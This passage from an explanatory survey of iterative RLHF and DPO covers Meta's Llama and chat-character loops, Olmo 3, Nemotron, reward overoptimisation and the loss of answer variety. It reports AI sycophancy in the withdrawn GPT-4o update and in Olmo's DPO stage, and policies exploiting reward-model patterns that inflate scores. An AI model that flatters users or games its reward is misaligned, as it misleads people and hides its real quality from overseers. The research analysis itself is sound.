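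Until V4, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the best reward model available at the time selected the answers. After that, the team applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model, then sampled again from the resulting model. Rejection sampling takes all its answers from the policy as it was at the start of the round, while PPO samples from a policy that changes with every update. Repeated rounds narrow this difference because each new version supplies fresh samples for rejection sampling.

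The sampling temperature that produced the highest-scoring answers changed as training went on. After RLHF, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers. V3 trained only on samples from V2 and lost some of its earlier skills, so the team also trained later versions on the best samples from all previous versions.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, which were presumably better than any they would have sampled themselves, but were off-policy. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of training on the larger model's answers for later study. In the PPO stage, which lasted 200 to 400 iterations, models learned from their own answers. If the prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer, or the safety model's score was below 0.15, the reward was that safety score. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness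 model's score.

Between versions, Meta had to check whether a higher reward meant better answers. The team first compared candidate models using the latest reward models, which was cheap and fast, and later had people evaluate the major versions. As a safeguard, it also scored answers with a separate reward model trained on public preference data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this. The next batch of comparisons included answers from both the new and previous versions, so annotators compared the two at no extra cost.

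The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version had a smaller lead, but its win rate was still above 60%. Human judges, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and rated 31.5% as ties, so the model won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

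The five versions show that quality kept rising over several rounds, but they don't show how much of the rise came from fresh comparisons, because each version also had more comparisons and prompts than the one before, and the last stage added a new algorithm. Meta didn't run an equivalent of Anthropic's test with equal amounts of old and new data.

### Llama 3's six rounds

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds and used DPO in place of PPO. Each round had the same order:

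1. Annotators chatted with several recent models. At each turn they compared answers from two different models, and sometimes improved the better one by editing it or asking the model to revise it.
2. The team trained a reward model, starting from the base model, on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The latest chat model, usually the best one from the previous round, wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected one.
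4. The team fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers, along with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. It then trained the resulting model by DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Meta trained the reward model on every batch of comparisons because it has to score a wide range of answers. For DPO, Meta used mostly the newest batches because their answers came from the strongest models so far and were therefore closest to what the policy being trained would write. These answers were still not fully on-policy, since other models had written them. Both steps left out pairs that annotators had rated nearly equal. Meta also dropped the margin it had used in Llama 2's reward-model loss, after finding that it helped less as the data grew. When an annotator had edited an answer, the reward model was trained on three ranked answers instead of two.

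Meta had tried PPO again, but DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on precise instructions. To keep DPO stable, the team excluded formatting tokens from the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. The team also added the supervised loss on the chosen answer, scaled by 0.2. At each stage of training, it averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings.

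As the model improved from round to round, Meta also had annotators write more complex prompts that targeted its weaknesses. This should slow the growth of near ties, since a harder prompt leaves more room for one answer to be clearly better. General English still made up 82% of the comparisons, with 7% on code, 6% on reasoning and tools, and 5% in other languages.

Like the earlier projects, the Llama 3 team restarted the policy in every round. Restarting lets a team drop data that turned out to be bad, such as answers full of exclamation marks, without having to undo its effect on the policy. Habits can still pass from round to round because the new policy imitates answers that the old one wrote.

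### What recent recipes have kept

Recent published recipes still sample from the current policy, often at every update, and many use a learned reward model. But most involve fewer rounds of collecting human comparisons than earlier ones.

Meta has kept the whole loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions built between January 2024 and September 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. After each release, annotators judge which of two replies is more engaging in conversations from internal testers and real users. The team trains new reward models on these judgments, builds a new set of selected answers from the latest user conversations, and then applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. To stop the reward models from learning superficial cues, the team filters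 out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.

Meta built models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, so annotators' preferences remained the main reward, and Meta used only those two predictions of user behaviour to help select answers for rejection sampling.

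Meta released eight of the versions to the public and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven increased engagement relative to the baseline, the best by 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. Over the whole project, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. This is unusually strong evidence for a loop of this kind, because it comes from real use over many rounds and not from a reward model's scores. But engagement is different from helpfulness, since a character can hold people's attention without doing them any good. As with Llama 2, the tests also compare whole versions, so they do not show what the fresh comparisons contributed.

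General-purpose models have moved further from the original loop. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues document every stage of developing a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, the models go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning once each, and no annotator compares answers for the DPO stage. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team collected answers to 200,000 prompts from two Qwen3 models. It labelled the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's as rejected, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better.

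The contrast between the two answers was essential. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more varied set of pairs in the version for ordinary chat, where 125,000 pairs rely on the difference in model size, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and 10,000 cover conversations of several turns. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs based on model size.

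In Olmo 3's last training stage, programs check answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and a language model grades open-ended chat. This stage raised the 32-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3% to 57.9%. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which DPO had raised from 42.2% to 69.7%, fell to 59.8%. Another round of preference training might have recovered some of that loss, but the recipe did not include one.

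NVIDIA still uses human comparisons, but two of its recipes take them from existing datasets. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that writes critiques and is trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from a public chatbot site, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data for its RLHF stage, where the reward model compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. Such a reward model has to judge a policy whose answers no one has compared. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which this kind of reward model handles unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models do. That may reduce the need for fresh data, but Raychev and colleagues found that their more accurate reasoning judges usually produced policies with lower peaks.

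In the newest of these recipes, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model, Super, went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and RLHF. NVIDIA also trained specialised "teacher" models for video reasoning, using tools on images, and alignment. It combined their skills in Super through on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that its teachers give to each token. Lightning, the smaller model, had no RLHF stage.

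Some of the human work has moved from judging answers to designing tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatic checks or rubrics as a standard stage of training. It reports training Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on five sets of expert-written tasks. Training on the software-engineering set raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming test, from 86.9% to 92.1% without new comparisons between answers.

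The strongest closed models may still depend on repeated human comparisons, but the developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published how many new comparisons they use in each round of training. Outsiders cannot reproduce Meta's results with chat characters because the underlying conversations are private. Olmo 3's developers released all their own data, but the model was trained on answers from Qwen3 32B, whose base version and pretraining data are not public. If human comparisons shaped those answers, they also influenced Olmo 3, and nobody outside Qwen's developer can trace that influence.

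## What degrades over repeated rounds, and what prevents it

Anthropic and Meta trained each new reward model on both old and new comparisons and restarted the policy every round, but neither published a test of the alternatives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests them in a simulation small enough to repeat many times.

### Four simulated rounds

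The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and PPO trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated almost every setting with eight random seeds. The KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation, because moving 200 nats from the starting point lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

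After the first round, a developer has to decide what to carry over. The reward model can train on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample of constant size drawn from every round. The policy can then optimise the newest reward model's score, or combine all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single model. The policy itself can restart from the SFT model, continue from where it stopped, or start from a point in between. With $\theta$ for a policy's weights, the in-between option sets

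$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

where $\eta = 1$ means continuing from the last policy.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and it dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. Training the reward model on all the comparisons gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

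Some of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the first round may have had too few. But the runs that used only the newest comparisons had 1,000 in every round and still clearly improved on the first round. The main difference between rounds was which policy had written the answers, so this is more direct evidence that fresh comparisons help than Anthropic's or Meta's projects could provide, although it rests on only four seeds.

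With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining several brought no clear benefit over using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the comparisons. Both methods run every past reward model throughout the policy's training, so they need more compute with each round.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, so a better reward model helps little once the good ones have almost disappeared. Starting from a point between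 the SFT model and the previous round's policy gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the SFT model discards the previous round's optimisation each time, which limits how much the policy can improve.

The gains flattened after about three rounds, and no combination of choices eliminated overoptimisation. Even where the two reward models' average scores were close, their score distributions moved apart again at high divergence. Ideally, a reward model would stay the same when retrained on the answers of a policy optimised against it. The known conditions for converging to that point require a small change in the reward model to cause only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO does not generally meet them, because a slightly different reward can favour a very different policy.

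### How far the simulation can guide larger projects

The ranking of methods probably transfers better than the numbers. A divergence of 200 nats is extreme compared with the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,024 sampling, even allowing for the greater divergence that reinforcement learning needs for the same gain. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the divergence at which quality peaked, which is some reason to trust results from a small policy. But reward model size did change the results in this study, so the finding that combined reward models add little is the least likely to hold at a larger scale.

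The gold model also applies the same standard in every round, while human judges disagree and may get used to a policy's style. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model cannot reveal human judges' own errors.

The flattening after three rounds may not be a general limit, because each round added only 1,000 comparisons on a fixed kind of instruction. Meta asked for harder prompts as Llama 3 improved, and Meta's chat characters were still gaining engagement after many more versions. Restarting the policy and keeping old comparisons are safer lessons because they match what the large projects did.

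### When answers become too similar

The loss of variety that prevented recovery in the simulation can also occur with an accurate reward model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that both RLHF and DPO greatly exaggerate majority preferences. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and 60% of judges prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry rewards differ by log 1.5. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it favours the first answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the top of the usual range, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. If the next round starts from this policy and the judges still prefer the first answer by 60 to 40, the odds become about 3,300 to 1.

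Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens over many such rounds. They mainly study a relative of DPO that rewards an answer for its average chance of winning a comparison. Leaving out the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1, each round computes

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \alpha \log \pi_t + (1-\alpha)\log \rho + \eta\,P\mu_t$$

Here $\rho$ is a fixed starting model, and $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference model follows the latest policy $\pi_t$. The matrix $P$ contains the probability that each answer beats each other answer, and $\mu_t$ describes which answers the judges compare. $\eta$ is now the strength of the update.

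Each round's effect carries into the next with weight $\alpha$, into the one after with weight $\alpha^2$, and so on. If an answer has the same advantage every round, the total effect approaches $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of a single round, which is ten times at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 1$ the total grows without limit. A fixed reference, with $\alpha = 0$, prevents this build-up. Chen and colleagues prove that when $\alpha = 1$ and judges' preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking, the policy eventually gives a single answer every time. If preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can instead swing between answers without settling.

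With $\lambda$ as the share of compared answers that come from the latest policy, the process is certain to settle if

$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert_2 < 1$$

The last factor measures how far the preferences are from even. A developer can therefore gain stability with a more fixed reference, weaker updates or a larger share of answers from an older source. When preferences are consistent, these changes limit concentration but do not remove it. Chen and colleagues tested the equations on sets of four answers with human ratings and did not train a language model. Of these sets, 4,924 had a consistent ranking and only 118 had circular preferences, so loss of variety looks like the more common danger.

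Concentrating on one answer is harmless when it is the only right one, but harmful on open-ended tasks. It also makes the next round less productive. If the spread in quality halves, so does the gain from best-of-n sampling, and a judge's comparison of two nearly identical answers is less informative. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the loss of variety spreads between prompts. As reinforcement learning concentrated a model's answers on questions it had solved, the model also tried fewer different answers on questions it had not solved, where it most needed variety.

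Reward models also have trouble telling similar answers apart. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that late in training their reward model often gave nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group. To fix this, they updated a small part of the reward model at every step, using the policy's internal state, and encouraged larger differences between scores. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs no new labels because it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected ones, but this also means it has no outside evidence to correct a bias in those scores.

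Preference training is not always the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between answers. The table shows how much variety each training stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's.

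| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Ordinary chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The reasoning version's SFT answers came from only two other models, which probably explains the steep early loss of variety. The chat version started from the same SFT model, but further training on answers from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A third group of models skipped SFT and DPO and kept 93% of the variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning version and 80% for the chat version.

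Part of the decline in variety is harmless, because some of the variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on precise instructions. Less varied answers still made repeated sampling less useful. On the programming tasks, the reasoning version solved 87.7% in a single attempt and the chat version 81.2%, but with 16 attempts the chat version solved 98.2% and the reasoning version 95.7%.

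*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's answers can also vary more than the text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. More variety is therefore not always better, and developers need to know how much the task calls for.

### Losing earlier skills

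A policy can also lose abilities that the current round does not train. The third version of Llama 2-Chat, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta said that adding back samples from earlier versions solved the problem, but it published no figures.

The "alignment tax" is the loss of general abilities that comes with training on preferences. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it during repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning of OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at French-to-English translation and reading comprehension. Its scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell, so a check after the first few iterations would have missed that decline.

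Lin and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and keeping the new model's outputs close to the old one's. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best compromise was usually to average the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

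Moving $a$ from 0 toward 1 keeps more of the reward but less of the old abilities. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original. Choosing separate values of $a$ for different groups of layers improved the trade-off further, a result that also held on the larger Mistral-7B.

Mixing in old data was less effective than averaging, doing worse on two of three benchmarks even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. This is consistent with Meta's experience, because Meta wanted to restore skills that appeared in earlier samples it still had. Lin and colleagues wanted to protect everything the model had learned in pretraining, and their old data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. Old samples work well for restoring skills that are known to have degraded, but averaging also protects skills that nobody thought to test.

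Some comparisons cause more forgetting than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer, measured per token, and ran DPO on each group separately. Training on the group where the model favoured either answer least lowered general benchmark scores by 0.08 points, while training on a group where it favoured one much more strongly lowered them by 0.84. Both improved the policy's agreement with held-out preferences by 3.33 points. If the model already strongly favours the chosen answer, it learns little from the comparison, but training still changes it. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that requires large changes to the weights.

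Pairs that differed greatly in length also tended to cause more forgetting, because length then dominates the update. Kim and colleagues therefore remove the riskiest pairs before training. The losses in this test were small, and agreement with held-out preferences only shows that the policy ranks answers better, which doesn't mean it writes better ones. But the result suggests another advantage of on-policy data, since two samples from the same model are less likely to differ greatly in probability than answers from two different models.

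### How errors pass from one DPO round to the next

Each DPO round measures change relative to a reference model, and many projects use the policy from the previous round. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \cdots + r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward implied by the comparisons in round $t$. Errors that differ from round to round partly cancel in this sum, while an error that recurs, such as a preference for long answers, grows with every round. The KL penalty does little to stop it because it only limits the distance from the previous policy, which already contains the earlier errors.

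Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a gold reward model labelling new answers after each round. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs to imitate judges' mistakes. Their remedy replaces the usual reference model with an average of the weights of all the policies so far. A short training step sets each policy's share of the average, with a term that prevents it from relying on only one policy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answer to the SFT model's.

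| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO kept improving with correct labels, but it got worse in the third round when 10% of labels were swapped. The drop of 1.8 points is weak evidence alone, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which removed most of the advantage over the SFT model. Fu and Xue's explanation is that errors accumulate through the reference model. This may not be complete, because random mistakes should partly cancel. The responses in later pairs may also have been closer in quality, leaving less real difference to outweigh the wrong labels.

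The averaged reference helped most when labels were fairly reliable. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about preferences, so no choice of reference can recover them. At 10% noise, the learned weights reached 68.4% in the third round, while equal weights for every past policy reached 63.7%. A version of DPO that corrects its loss for the expected share of wrong labels reached 65.9%, so part of the benefit can be had without averaging models.

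A consistent preference can strengthen a trait even without labeling errors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models to show traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the latest model's answers were always labeled as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the previous policy, the traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. In the one setting where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second round.

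GPT-4o-mini often still graded the answers as coherent, so a general quality check could miss the change. In one example, the sentences had become very short by the fourth round. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers was much safer. It usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it, because imitation without selection does not favour the more extreme answers.

The experiment used small models, small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. It also built in the preference for newer answers, so it shows what a steady preference can do, not how often people have one. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for such a preference, because users may consistently prefer a model that agrees with them.

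### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something close to this happened with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on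 short-term feedback. It did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. If users tend to reward agreement, the resulting bias will look like an improvement in a test of how much they like the new model. Meta was more cautious with its chat characters, for which annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

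Restarting the policy would not necessarily have prevented the problem. OpenAI says it usually starts from a pretrained base model, then applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A restart removes habits that an earlier policy acquired, but training on a biased reward can produce them again in a single round.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up but is less likely to reward an answer just for being pleasant to read.

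## How many comparisons the loop needs, and which ones to ask for

Careful human comparisons cost far more to collect than thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic used about 118,000 of them to train for helpfulness and Meta used more than 1.4 million for Llama 2, but neither company established how many it needed. The number needed depends on how the loop uses each comparison and which responses people compare.

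### Signs that more data stops helping

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and found that most ways of scaling up reinforcement learning soon stopped helping. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5 using four sampled answers per prompt, and to 53.6 using sixteen. When they trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but most of the benchmark improvement came early.

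Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. This may be partly because larger policies start from a higher level, as Gao and colleagues found in their simulation. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original set of one million and saw no improvement (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answers above reference answers that were supposed to be very good. The team read the highest-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

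The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder to learn and harder to exploit. This selection, combined with an early emphasis on mathematics and code, raised the larger model's overall score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead lowered performance.

Both studies varied the prompts, the samples or the size of the models, but trained the policy against a reward model that received no new comparisons. They are good evidence that old comparisons eventually stop helping, but they provide little evidence about the value of new ones. Hou and colleagues found that reward models keep improving with more data, especially with more varied prompts. For a training set of a given size, many mathematics questions with a few solutions each worked better than fewer questions with many solutions.

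### Four schedules for the same comparisons

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported much larger gains from changing when the loop collects comparisons and which ones it collects. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts, grouped into batches of 64, and collected one comparison per prompt. The table shows their four schedules.

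| Schedule | Answers compared | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the SFT model | One reward model on all the comparisons, then one policy |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | A new reward model and policy each time, on all comparisons so far |
| Online | Random pairs from the current policy | Small updates to both models after every batch |
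| Information-directed exploration | The current policy's most uncertain pairs | As in the online schedule, plus a model of uncertainty |

The periodic schedule resembles the rounds that laboratories run. A period of 400 batches contains 25,600 comparisons, so 200,000 comparisons make about eight rounds. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining. The online schedule avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models.

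The policy learns from pairs of answers. For an answer $y$ paired with $y'$, the update follows

$$\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi, \pi)$$

Here $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ would win, and the anchor $\bar\pi$ is a moving average of earlier policies, like the one in J-BOND. The KL term is summed over the answer's tokens. Every pair enters the update twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning and $\epsilon$ is zero, the first answer gets a signal of +0.23 and the second gets −0.23.

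With $\epsilon$ at zero, online training improved the policy for a while, and then performance collapsed. Reverting to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate helped, but less than adding a small positive $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, for example, the two signals would be +0.28 and −0.18.

The paper does not explain why the constant works. If the answers were an exact random sample from the policy, the constant's effects on different answers would cancel on average. But the algorithm samples each token from only the five most likely ones, and it picks many of the training pairs by their scores, so the constant probably moves probability towards plausible text. That would counteract the problem seen in DPO, where both answers in a pair can lose probability to text that nobody has judged.

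The online schedule also gets more training out of each comparison. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the judge compares two of them. The policy then trains on that pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores among the 16. It also trains on two high-low pairs for each prompt in a second batch of 64, for which the judge provides no comparisons. Versions that updated the policy without a reward model did clearly worse, which fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model is useful mainly for scoring new answers.

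### Asking about the most uncertain pair

Information-directed exploration replaces the random choice of which two answers to compare. To estimate the reward model's uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to it, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. The random networks keep the members different, so their predictions should agree only where training on the comparisons has made them similar.

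Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member $z$ predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the algorithm sends the judge the pair on which the predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\left[P_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

Choosing the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble's predictions is different from choosing the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 members predict 50%, the variance is zero, and one more label would only confirm that the two answers are about equally good. If half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a single label is strong evidence against one of the two groups.

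In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

### A tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Information-directed exploration matched the offline schedule's win rate with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, where the offline schedule used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in data efficiency in earlier work at two to five times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) gives similar figures for two earlier methods, one of which reduced the number of labels by 33% to 68% and the other by half.

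Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, since the periodic and online schedules compared random pairs and still did much better than the offline one. The paper also describes the offline and periodic schedules as using the update rule without the constant $\epsilon$. The offline schedule is also a weak baseline, since Anthropic and Meta had been collecting comparisons in rounds for years.

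The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million comparisons, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the policy ties with the SFT model and $b$ sets how quickly its losses shrink after that. Each schedule has its own $a$ and $b$. The projection says that the offline schedule would need a billion comparisons to match exploration with one million, which extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 prompts available for training.

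The tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons was measured, but the thousandfold gain at a million depends on a formula that nobody has tested at that scale, and small errors in the fit would change it a great deal. Together, the two gains imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for the offline schedule. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The curve also assumes that every schedule would eventually win every comparison, whereas the results of Hou and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training level off well before that.

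### What a simulated judge can establish

A simulator made all the comparisons. It scored both answers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, then chose one at random, with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry rule gives for those scores. The same simulator evaluated the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts.

The comparison between schedules is fair because all four had the same judge. The results show that the algorithm can quickly learn the preferences of a much larger model, even from noisy choices. They do not show that people would prefer the outputs, because a more efficient algorithm may only learn the simulator's biases sooner, and the same simulator would then reward those biases in the evaluation.

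Real raters also complicate the choice of pairs because, unlike the simulator, they disagree with one another, their standards can drift, and their preferences need not follow a single score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the same maximum-variance rule on human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They used an ensemble to pick one comparison at a time from 16 candidates, up to a total of 4,096. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other selection rules did no better.

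One reason they gave was that the members of the ensemble all came from one pretrained model and were too similar, so their disagreement was a poor guide to their errors, with a correlation of at most 0.36. The other was that the noise in human choices varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to hide the model's uncertainty. The fixed random networks in the DeepMind ensemble may solve the first problem, but only a test with people can show whether the second remains.

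The older result is not decisive either, because the reward model had only 417 million parameters and the rule had to choose among existing pairs of summaries. Gleave and Irving note that generating new pairs might have helped more.

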